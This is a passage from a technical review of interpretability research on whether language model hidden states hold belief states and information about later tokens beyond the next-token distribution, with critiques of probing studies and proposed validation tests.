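When two beliefs give the same next-token prediction, the model needs the same output for both, so training does not reward the last layer for keeping them apart. Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) prove this in *The Belief State Transformer* with two equally likely sequences, ACA and BCB. The letter after the first A or B is always C, so a network can compute the same final vector after either one. That vector contains no information about the third letter, but the network can still predict it perfectly because attention can retrieve the first letter when the network reaches C.

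Hu and colleagues define a belief state strictly, as a vector from which one can sample the whole rest of the sequence. Hong defines a weaker property, sufficiency for predicting only the next token, which is all that next-token training requires.

Training a network to predict every later token separately does not guarantee a belief state either. Hu and colleagues show this with the sequences DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA, where D means the third letter repeats the second and S means it differs. After either D or S, the second letter is equally likely to be A or B, and so is the third. The network can therefore represent D and S with the same vector and still predict each letter separately as well as possible. But that vector does not record whether the first letter was D or S, which is needed to work out the third letter from the second.

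The last layer of the tiny networks had plenty of room for the distinction. Their vocabulary has only two tokens, so the output distribution is described by a single number, and at least 63 of the 64 directions in the normalised final state don't affect it. In a large language model, the log-probabilities normally determine the whole normalised final state, so a result from the last layer of a tiny network may not carry over.

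No layer is guaranteed to represent belief states linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the XOR process perfectly but does not represent the process's belief states linearly, so an affine probe would miss them.

### Belief states in large open models

Large models can predict such data without being trained on it. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that the models' accuracy approached the theoretical optimum when the prompt contained a sequence from the process. Balcells and colleagues looked for belief states inside six such models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with about 2 to 9 billion parameters. They used ten versions each of four kinds of process, with ten prompts per process. Each prompt was a sequence of 20,000 letters (F, Q and sometimes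 V).

The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and then levelled off. At that point the largest model, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted about as well as an ideal observer who remembers only the last three to five tokens. On 10 of the 40 processes, the smallest model, Gemma-4-E2B, did no better than an observer who remembers only the last token.

The researchers fitted a separate linear probe for each layer and sequence. They trained it on 1,000 random positions from the last 5,000 and tested it on the other 4,000. For each process and model, the best layer's probe reached an *R*² between 0.83 and 0.99, while probes for shuffled or random beliefs scored extremely low.

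These processes change state slowly, so a random split puts test positions right next to training positions with almost the same belief. Balcells and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a continuous block of training positions, and with different sequences for training and testing. The median *R*² was 0.986 with the random split, 0.970 with the block and 0.976 with separate sequences. The exception was the Arch family, where Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.88 on the slowest version with the random split but only 0.64 with the block and 0.74 with separate sequences.

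A high *R*² can also come from simpler features. The researchers generated sequences in which each letter depended only on the one before it, then used probes to try to recover what an observer of the full process would believe after reading the last few letters. The probes did surprisingly well on these sequences, except in the Arch family, but for most processes they did better on sequences from the full process.

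A hidden state that stores recent tokens may let a probe decode much of the belief, so a conditional measurement should include the last few tokens in its baseline. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared 12 LLMs with several prediction algorithms on 75 hidden Markov models, and no single algorithm matched the LLMs in every case. They also trained a one-layer transformer on one process, and it learned to predict from a fixed window of recent tokens.

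### Comparing hidden states with the true probabilities

Balcells and colleagues tested whether the hidden states encoded only the next-token prediction. They fitted a second regression that predicted the belief states from the true next-token probabilities, and subtracted its *R*² from the *R*² of the probe on the hidden states. They then repeated this with the logarithms of the true probabilities.

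The matrix that converts beliefs into next-token probabilities limits how much of the belief those probabilities can preserve. In the Wing process with the settings 0.98 and 0.4, for example, the first and third internal states each have a 1 per cent chance of emitting a 0, while the second has a 39.7 per cent chance. The next-token probabilities therefore determine how likely the second state is, but not how the remaining probability is divided between the first and third.

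| Family | Internal states | Tokens | Dimensions of the belief visible in the next-token probabilities | Advantage of hidden states over the true probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | 3 | 3 | 2 of 2 | Impossible |
| Arch | 4 | 3 | 2 of 3 | Mixed, but positive over their logarithms |
| Wing | 3 | 2 | 1 of 2 | Positive, also over their logarithms |
| Strata | 3 | 2 | 1 of 2 | Positive, also over their logarithms |

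In Mess3, the true probabilities predict the beliefs with an *R*² of exactly 1, so no hidden state can do better, and the hidden states showed no advantage. In Arch, the hidden states ranged from slightly worse than the true probabilities at every layer to better at most layers. For most models, they were better at most layers in about half of the versions. Across the other processes, the advantage was generally larger where the true probabilities left more of the belief unexplained. The correlations between the two were between 0.85 and 1.00, except in Arch with logarithms, where they were between 0.43 and 0.88.

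The score is measured relative to a baseline, so it can be negative even when the hidden state adds information. Some Arch processes have negative scores, but the model's hidden state may still carry belief information about them beyond the next-token probabilities.

The baseline also uses the true distribution instead of the model's output. The true distribution is more accurate, which makes it harder to beat. But it contains only two or three numbers, while the model's output covers a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, and the tiny probabilities of irrelevant tokens may contain further information about the belief. A hidden state might therefore predict the belief better than the true probabilities do, but no better than the model's full log-probabilities.

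### Extra belief information that adds no bits

The target in these experiments is the belief state and not a later token, which turns out to matter a great deal. The transition matrices that Balcells and colleagues list share a simple structure. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability λ, and otherwise picks one of its states at random, each with equal probability. This gives an exact formula for the token *k* places ahead:

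P(token at *t* + *k*) = λᵏ⁻¹ × P(same token at *t* + 1) + (1 − λᵏ⁻¹) × overall frequency of that token

In the Wing example, λ is 0.97 and the overall frequency of 0 is 0.139. If the next token is 0 with probability 0.01, the token after it is 0 with probability 0.97 × 0.01 + 0.03 × 0.139 = 0.014, no matter what the rest of the belief is.

The formula contains no other part of the belief state, so in all 40 processes the belief state gives exactly 0 bits about any single later token beyond what the true next-token probabilities give. The same holds for Random-Random-XOR, where every token two or more places ahead is a coin flip whatever the internal state. Both studies found hidden states that contain more than the next-token prediction, but on these processes the extra content does not help predict any single later token.

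Information about the current state becomes useful once the next token is known. If an observer is certain that the Wing process is in its first state, or certain that it is in its third, the next token has a 1% probability of being 0. If a 0 appears, the process moves from the first state to the second, where another 0 has a probability of 39.7%, or from the third state to the first, where the probability is only 1%.

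A conditional probe with later tokens as its target would give the result in bits. But it could show a gain on these processes just because the hidden states often predict the next token better than the model's output does, if that output is the only baseline. Including the true probabilities in the baseline removes this gain, and the correct answer is then 0. Also adding the actual next token would test whether the rest of the belief information helps to predict later tokens.

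### Steering without changing the next-token prediction

Balcells and colleagues also fitted a map from beliefs to hidden states and used it to install a different belief in the hidden states at the last few positions. The model's output moved towards the next-token probabilities implied by the new belief. Installing random beliefs did not have this effect. But every belief includes a next-token prediction, so the change in that prediction alone could have moved the output.

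In an appendix, the researchers address this by changing the belief only in directions that leave the next-token probabilities the same. In the Wing process, this means moving probability between the first and third internal states. At one layer and the last 5,000 positions, they moved the belief 90 per cent of the way to the furthest valid point, then used probes to look for the change at later layers. They left out Mess3, where no such direction exists.

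Later layers kept a change to the belief when the researchers made it in the second half of the network, but tended to restore the original value when they made it earlier. Persistence alone is weak evidence, because each layer adds to the hidden state, so any change stays unless a later layer cancels it. The researchers therefore repeated the test with changes of the same size in random directions. The network cancelled the belief change at fewer insertion layers than the random changes, but where it did, the original value was more likely to last. This pattern held for the Qwen and Llama models but not for Gemma. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, because the random test used the exact direction of the change, while the belief probe had to learn its direction.

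Balcells and colleagues say it is unresolved whether the additional information influences predictions at later positions. A researcher could test this directly with the Wing process by moving the belief from the third state to the first at position *t*, supplying a 0 as the next token, and checking whether the model's probability of another 0 rises from about 1 per cent towards 40. If it did not rise, the model might be recomputing the state from the earlier, unaltered tokens.

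They also warn that they chose processes with low entropy and distinctive belief geometry, so the results may not hold for other processes. Linear regression can find apparent structure in low-dimensional targets, and the models may represent some other feature from which a probe can infer the belief. The 2026 study by Dai and colleagues found information about prediction algorithms in early layers that later computation bypassed, which supports testing separately whether a model uses the information a probe finds.

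### A recipe for validating an estimator

Processes like these can test whether conditional probing gives the correct value. A good set includes at least one process where the belief state adds information and one where it does not. In this table, the baseline contains the true next-token probabilities, and the target is the token two places ahead. For the copy and XOR processes, the observer has already inferred the phase.

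| Process | What the belief state adds | What it adds when the baseline also has the realised next token |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1/3 bit | 1/3 bit |
| XOR | 0 bits | 1/3 bit |
| Mess3 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Wing (0.98, 0.4) | 0 bits | Above 0, but less than 0.003 bits |

The steps are as follows.

1. **Calculate the correct answer.** Run the ideal observer over a long sequence. If η is the belief, T the transition matrix and M the matrix that turns beliefs into next-token probabilities, the forecast for the token *k* places ahead is ηTᵏ⁻¹M. The average entropy of these forecasts is the loss with the belief state. For the loss without it, average the forecasts over all positions that share the same next-token probabilities, and take the entropy of the result.
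2. **Test the probes without a language model.** Give the baseline probe the true probabilities and the combined probe the true probabilities and the belief state. If the gain is wrong here, the fault lies in the probe family or the training. Affine probes, for example, will miss the third of a bit in the XOR process.
3. **Make the belief state as large as a hidden state.** Multiply it by a random matrix that turns it into, say, 4,096 numbers, and add a few thousand irrelevant random numbers. The correct answer stays the same, so a lower gain than in step 2 points to a shortage of training data.
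4. **Use real hidden states.** Train a small transformer on the process, or prompt a large model with a long sequence. Measure the gain over the true probabilities, then over the model's probabilities for the process's own tokens, and finally over its full log-probabilities.
5. **Use separate sequences for training and testing**, and repeat everything with new sequences to see how much the estimates vary.

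For the first baseline in step 4, the answer from step 1 is an upper limit on the estimate. The belief state contains everything in the prefix that helps to predict later tokens, so an ideal predictor can't gain more from a hidden state than from the belief state. An estimate clearly above the limit means the baseline probe is using the true probabilities badly. This is easy to fix, because a small network can learn almost any function of two or three numbers. An estimate below the limit is harder to interpret, because the model may not have learned the belief state. That is the more likely explanation if steps 2 and 3 gave the right answer.

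Changing how a transformer is trained makes it possible to check an estimator on a specific layer. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) add an objective to the usual one, training the transformer to make its next final hidden state predictable from the current one and the next token. They prove that the final hidden state must be a belief state if the network meets both objectives perfectly. On the copy process, an estimator applied to the last layer of such a network should therefore find about a third of a bit of information about later tokens beyond what the true next-token probabilities provide. The last layer of an ordinary network may contain no such additional information.

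### A harder test in natural-looking text

Sequences built from two or three letters are much simpler than language. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) uses more realistic data by having Gemma-2-2B write ordinary text while an added vector pushes its hidden states in one of eight directions. The active direction is the hidden variable. The directions are arranged in a ring, and at each token the active one stays the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise switches to one of its two neighbours. Because Jerpelea knows these probabilities and can run Gemma with each of the eight directions, Jerpelea can compute the ideal observer's beliefs about the active direction at every token.

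A transformer with 110 million parameters, trained only on this text, represented those beliefs with an *R*² of 0.49 at its best layer. A probe identified the active direction 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent for the ideal observer. But a second transformer, trained on text where the variable jumped to any of the other seven directions, reached an *R*² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the first transformer's score therefore came from detecting the active direction in the recent text, and only about 0.08 came from learning how the variable moves around the ring. Before the variable's first move in each document, when the ring structure gives no advantage, the two transformers scored the same.

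The same setup could test conditional probing on a large vocabulary. A researcher can calculate the true next-token probabilities and estimate the two-step forecast by sampling next tokens, which gives the lowest loss that any probe could reach. But the loss of an ideal predictor with only the next-token probabilities remains unknown, so this test provides only a limit. Each token also provides only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats (0.07 to 0.14 bits) of evidence about the hidden variable, and the next-token probabilities already reflect part of what the observer knows about it, so the gain from this variable is likely to be small. An estimator would need to pass the easier tests first.

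## Judging published evidence that hidden states anticipate later tokens

Most published studies of later-token prediction use natural text, where nobody knows the correct answer, and few set out to measure what the hidden state adds to the output distribution. Their results can still be informative, but a reader has to work out what each probe predicted, which inputs it had and what the researchers compared it with.

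A graph of probe scores by layer can partly substitute for a missing baseline. A linear probe on the last layer's normalised state can extract only information that it could also extract from the log-probabilities, so a score that peaks there is no evidence of information beyond the output distribution. If the score peaks in a middle layer and then drops, the last layer's score can serve as the baseline, and the size of the drop is the baselined score. The middle layer then probably contains information that this kind of probe cannot get from the output distribution.

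### Future Lens

Pal and colleagues carried out one of the earliest of these studies in 2023. They compared four ways of reading later tokens from a single hidden state of GPT-J-6B:

- a linear map from the hidden state to the later token
- a linear map from the hidden state to the final hidden state at a later position, which the model's own decoder then turns into a token
- a transplant, which copies the hidden state into the same layer at the last token of an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and lets the model continue
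- a transplant into a *soft prompt*, in which ten trained vectors take the place of the unrelated words

The target was GPT-J's own top prediction at the later position. The researchers trained the linear maps on 100,000 positions and the soft prompts on 10,000, then tested every method on 1,000 more. They used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly.

The soft prompts were the most accurate, exceeding 48 per cent at some layers. A bigram table, which predicts a token from counts of token pairs, reached 20.1 per cent for the token two ahead. Pal and colleagues also list separate accuracies for short and long current tokens at layer 14, where the soft prompts worked best. Weighting these by how often each kind of token occurred gives the overall figures in the last column.

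| Method, two tokens ahead | Current token under 4 characters | Current token of 4 or more | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map to the vocabulary | 26.5% | 23.9% | 25% |
| Linear map to the final hidden state | 24.9% | 24.4% | 25% |
| Transplant into fixed words | 21.8% | 18.0% | 20% |
| Transplant into a soft prompt | 46.9% | 52.1% | 49% |

The linear maps receive only the hidden state, and at this layer they beat the bigram table by about 5 percentage points. With 1,000 test positions, the margin of error on each accuracy is nearly 3 points.

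The soft-prompt result looks much stronger, but the method gives GPT-J extra information. To predict the token two ahead, the researchers append the actual next token to the prompt and read off GPT-J's next prediction. In the Madison Square Garden example, the prompt therefore already contains "New" when GPT-J has to produce "York", and GPT-J might well succeed whichever hidden state the researchers had transplanted. At four tokens ahead, they append three actual tokens. This probably helps explain why accuracy fell so slowly with distance. For multi-token names, it was 44, 42 and 37 per cent at two, three and four tokens ahead.

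A proper control would use the same soft prompt and the same next token without a useful hidden state. The researchers also transplanted hidden states at the last layer, which is equivalent to this control. Later positions never use that layer's output, so a transplant there cannot affect the prediction two tokens ahead. Accuracy was highest at layer 14, which suggests that the transplanted state contributes something. The difference in accuracy between layer 14 and the last layer estimates that contribution better than the 29-point difference from the bigram table.

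Even the bigram baseline doesn't use GPT-J's output distribution. The soft prompts' accuracy rose steeply with GPT-J's confidence in its next token, which is a single number from that distribution, so a baseline that used the whole distribution would probably do much better.

### Eight tokens ahead in ordinary text

Ma and Rui obtained a negative result on ordinary text in 2026. They had Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B continue 1,200 passages from the Pile by greedy decoding, and trained linear probes on 1,000 of the passages to predict tokens in the continuations. The share of cases in which the correct token was among the probe's top five fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens ahead, it overlapped the score of a baseline that used only token frequencies, at every layer of all three models.

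Ma and Rui's experiment is too weak to support their conclusion that hidden states do not generally contain this kind of information about later text. A probe for Qwen3-32B maps 5,120 numbers to 151,936 tokens, which takes 778 million weights. The 200 test passages supplied about 21,000 positions, so the 1,000 training passages probably supplied about 105,000, or one for every 7,400 weights. With so little training data per weight, the probe could easily overfit and miss a real signal.

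The score also misses improvements that don't change a probe's top five guesses. Common tokens such as "the" and the comma are reasonable guesses in almost any context. If a hidden state encodes that a passage is about football, a good probe might raise the probability of "goal" from 0.0001 to 0.001 without changing its top five. Cross-entropy would reflect that improvement. Since a passage's topic should help a little even eight tokens ahead, finding no gain at all suggests a limit of the probes or the score rather than of the hidden states.

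The same researchers found a much stronger signal in rhyming couplets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 1,200 couplets, and the models under study completed the second lines. In one example, the first line ends in "fright" and the completed second line ends in "night". The researchers used probes to predict the second line's last word from hidden states at several positions, including the line break before that line. The rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break on average, yet probes at the line break did far better than probes for the token eight positions ahead in ordinary text.

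For this task, adding the output distribution to the baseline would probably not remove the gain. The next-token probabilities at the line break mostly concern how the second line begins, and an opening word such as "and" gives little information about how the line ends. The baseline's more important omission is the last word of the first line. Anyone who knows that word can list common rhymes for it, and the hidden state at the line break may only encode that word. Ma and Rui raise this possibility themselves.

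They compared probes at the line break with probes at the first word of the second line. The line break's largest advantage in any layer grew from 0.11 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 0.38 in the largest, but was indistinguishable from zero in the smaller Qwen3 and Llama 3 models. This comparison locates the information at the line break, but it does not measure what the hidden state adds to a baseline.

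### The word after "a" or "an"

*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* applies a version of the Future Lens linear map to the hidden state from which the model predicts an English article, to forecast the word after the article. Unlike the soft prompts, this probe does not receive the article. In three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, the probe's top five predictions included the correct word about 90 per cent of the time at the best layers.

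The control repeats the procedure with a randomly chosen token in place of the article, using the same kind of context and the same filter. The researchers also tested a larger model and two other languages in which the article depends on the sound of the next word:

| Model | Word after the article in the top five | Word after a random token in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, English | 81.8% | 45.1% |
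| Lucie-7B, French | 94.8% | 57.0% |
| Minerva-7B, Italian | 91.4% | 36.9% |

These large differences support the claim that models forecast the coming word especially well when its sound affects the article before it. But the control compares one kind of position with another, rather than comparing the hidden state with the output distribution at the same position.

The layers with the highest scores suggest that the hidden state adds little to a forecast made from the next-token log-probabilities. In the 70-billion-parameter model and the French one, the forecast was best at the final layer, so a linear map from the log-probabilities could forecast the word about as well. For example, a model that is about to write "an apple" may also give small probabilities to "apple" itself or to words that often precede it, and a probe given every log-probability can use them.

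The researchers then altered the hidden state along a single direction associated with whether the coming word starts with a vowel sound. At the best layers, this switched the model's preferred article in 84 to 90 per cent of cases in the three small models. The forecast feature appears to influence the next token directly, so it should be detectable in the output distribution. The researchers did not test whether the model uses the forecast again once it reaches the noun.

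### Whole responses and paragraphs

Other studies replace the single later token with a property of a longer text. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained small neural networks on the hidden states from which a model produces the first token of its reply. The networks predicted six properties of the greedy reply:

- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in a mathematical solution
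- the animal that appears in a story
- the multiple-choice answer given after an explanation
- whether an answer is correct
- whether the model's verdict on a factual claim matches the truth

In models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, the predicted lengths and step counts correlated with the real ones, and the other predictions beat chance. Probes trained on one dataset also worked on another, though less accurately. The probes needed no more than 128 hidden units.

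Dong and colleagues count any successful prediction of this kind as planning. By that standard, a probe that predicts a short answer because the prompt asks for two words would be evidence of planning. Subtler versions of this problem are likely throughout their results. Harder mathematical problems need more steps, and a question about why oceans matter invites a longer reply than a request for a date. Testing on a second dataset does not remove the problem, because difficulty and length are probably related there too. The study lacks a baseline predictor trained on the prompt text, like those that overturned some of the earlier probing results in Garg's study.

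The researchers compared the probes with the models' own estimates of how long their replies would be. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the real lengths, and most of the fine-tuned models did only slightly better. This shows that a probe can extract information about reply length that the model's own estimate lacks, but not that the probe predicts length better than a reader of the prompt could.

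The scores by layer are more helpful. Predictions of length and step count were best from the middle layers and got worse towards the end, which suggests the middle layers contain information a small network could not easily get from the output distribution. Predictions of the animal and the multiple-choice answer were best from later layers, so the output distribution may be nearly as good for predicting those.

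In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the whole next paragraph from Llama-3.2-3B's hidden states at the paragraph break before it. One method inserts the hidden states of every layer into a copy of the model with an otherwise blank context, which then generates text. The other uses a linear map to predict a 1,024-number summary of the next paragraph, which a separate decoder turns into text.

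Pochinkov and colleagues compared each generated text with the real paragraph by measuring the cosine similarity between the two texts' embeddings. Text from a blank context scored 0.20, the transplant 0.43 and the linear map 0.55. The model scored 0.50 when given only the first five tokens of the real paragraph and 0.82 when given the whole preceding text. The researchers therefore describe the hidden states as equivalent to about five tokens of the coming paragraph.

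Five tokens without context are a weak comparison because the hidden states come from a model that has processed the whole document. If the previous paragraph was about kidney disease, the next one probably is too, so a hidden state that records only the current topic will score well. Another language model's ratings fit this explanation. They placed 76 per cent of the linear map's texts in a related general field or closer, compared with 51 per cent of texts based on ten real tokens. But only 3 per cent of the linear map's texts matched the real paragraph in moderate detail, compared with 15 per cent for the transplant and 17 per cent for five real tokens. A better baseline would apply the same decoder to a summary of the previous paragraph.

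The transplant also includes the last layer, so the copied model begins with the original output distribution and often with the original first word. Pochinkov and colleagues partly separated this effect by mixing layers from two versions of a prompt. Both versions asked for a paragraph on cleaning a house, but one then asked for a paragraph on kidney disease and the other for one on monster trucks. In a 42-layer model, swapping layers 25 to 35 shifted the new text's similarity towards the other topic by 0.15 to 0.25. The output layer accounted for another 0.1, which they attribute to its influence on the first word.

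This is fairly good evidence that the middle layers carry topic information that does not depend on the first word. But the prompt named both topics, so the model only had to retrieve the second one at the paragraph break.

### Information that the model does not use

None of the probe scores above shows that the model relies on what the probe found. For example, Wu and colleagues trained transformers on an artificial task in which each input's sine could affect only the next ten targets. In the most extreme version, a target depended on earlier sines just 1 per cent of the time, so the chance that no later target would depend on a given sine was 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. Ordinary transformers still learned to compute the sines in advance, so a probe could have found them at positions where they had no later use.

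Wu and colleagues distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs to explain why hidden states contain information about later tokens. Their results with a myopic GPT-2 pointed mostly to breadcrumbs in natural text. They also tested whether the ordinary model gives up accuracy on the current token to help predict later ones. They trained another model that could read the ordinary model's earlier hidden states but only had to predict the next token. Its cross-entropy was 3.26, compared with 3.28 for the ordinary model, so the ordinary model gave up little accuracy.

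Researchers have to change a piece of information to find out whether a trained model uses that information. Ma and Rui did this for the couplets by *activation patching*. They replaced the hidden state at one layer and position with the state from a prompt whose first line ended in a different word, such as "fear" instead of "fright". They counted how often the model's second line rhymed with the new word.

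In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break at layer 33 produced the new rhyme 63 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval 48 to 78). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer, although probes had found the rhyme there. Patching the last word of the first line produced the new rhyme in all three models. Qwen and Llama apparently used the information at that word when generating the rhyme, and not the copy at the line break.

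The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, but a second method gave the same pattern. This method added the average difference between two rhyme groups to the hidden state. In Gemma, just five attention heads (the separate units in an attention module) accounted for about 90 per cent of the effect at the line break.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) includes this kind of intervention in its definition of planning. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature counts as planning if it promotes a specific later token and if suppressing the feature removes that token from the text, changes the next token and changes at least one token in between.

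Gemma-2-2B met these conditions in some programming tasks. In a task that sorted pairs by their second element, a feature promoted the token "1" eight tokens before it appeared, when the model was about to write a comma. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead and never wrote the "1". No feature met the conditions in a rhyming couplet, although Nainani and colleagues report that earlier work found Claude 3.5 Haiku plans the rhyme in a similar couplet.

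Because this definition requires an effect on the next token, it can disagree with a conditional measurement. Suppose a hidden state stores "Diego" while the model is certain that "San" comes next. Suppressing the stored city leaves "San" unchanged, so the feature fails the test, although it carries a full bit of information that the output distribution lacks and may determine the word after "San". Features that pass the test influence the next-token prediction, so some of their information should be visible in the output distribution.

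### Adding an intervention to a conditional measurement

A conditional measurement and an intervention can cover each other's gaps. The measurement can find information that is missing from the baseline, but not whether the model uses it. An intervention can show that a hidden state matters, but the effect may come from information that the output distribution already contains, as with the articles. A combined test on natural text could work as follows:

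1. Measure the conditional gain and choose a layer, below the last, where it is clearly positive.
2. Find pairs of contexts with similar output distributions but different later tokens, such as two that continue with "San" and then with "Diego" or "Francisco".
3. Copy the hidden state at the chosen layer from one context into the other.
4. Append the same next token, "San", in both the altered and unaltered runs, and compare the probabilities of "Diego" and "Francisco".
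5. Repeat the copy with a hidden state from a different context that has the same later token, and with random changes of the same size.

Because step 4 fixes the next token, the intervention cannot act by changing which word comes next. If the copied state raises the probability of "Francisco" and the controls in step 5 do not, later positions use information from that state. The copy also transfers everything else in the hidden state, so a stricter version would change only the direction that the combined probe uses to distinguish the two cities.

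The measured gain can be correct even if the intervention does not change the output. The model may be able to recover the city from an earlier word, as Qwen and Llama seem to do with rhymes. The researcher could then alter that earlier word's hidden states as well and check whether the output now depends on the copy at the later position.

### The studies and their controls

None of these studies includes the full output distribution in the baseline of its main comparison. The belief-state experiments on artificial data came closer by comparing hidden states with the true next-token probabilities. The conditional estimate in the compressed-code study concerned only the next decision. Adding the output distribution to the baseline for the linear probes would be fairly easy. Researchers who save the hidden states of every layer already have the final one, and after normalisation it can stand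 in for almost everything in the output distribution.

| Study | Target | Main comparison | Did the probe receive the actual next token? | Did the baseline include the full output distribution? | Did the researchers test whether the model uses the information? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues, linear maps | GPT-J's later predictions | Bigram table | No | No | No |
| Pal and colleagues, soft prompts | GPT-J's later predictions | Bigram table | Yes | No | Only in an unrelated prompt |
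| Ma and Rui, ordinary text | Greedy continuation | Token frequencies | No | No | No |
| Ma and Rui, couplets | Last word of the second line | Probes at later positions | No | No | Yes |
| *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* | Word after the article | Words after random tokens | No | No | Yes, for the choice of article |
| Dong and colleagues | Six properties of the greedy reply | Chance | No | No | No |
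| Pochinkov and colleagues | Next paragraph | Blank context or up to ten real tokens | No | No | Only in a blank context |
| Nainani and colleagues | Later tokens that a feature promotes | Output before and after suppressing the feature | No probe | No | Yes |
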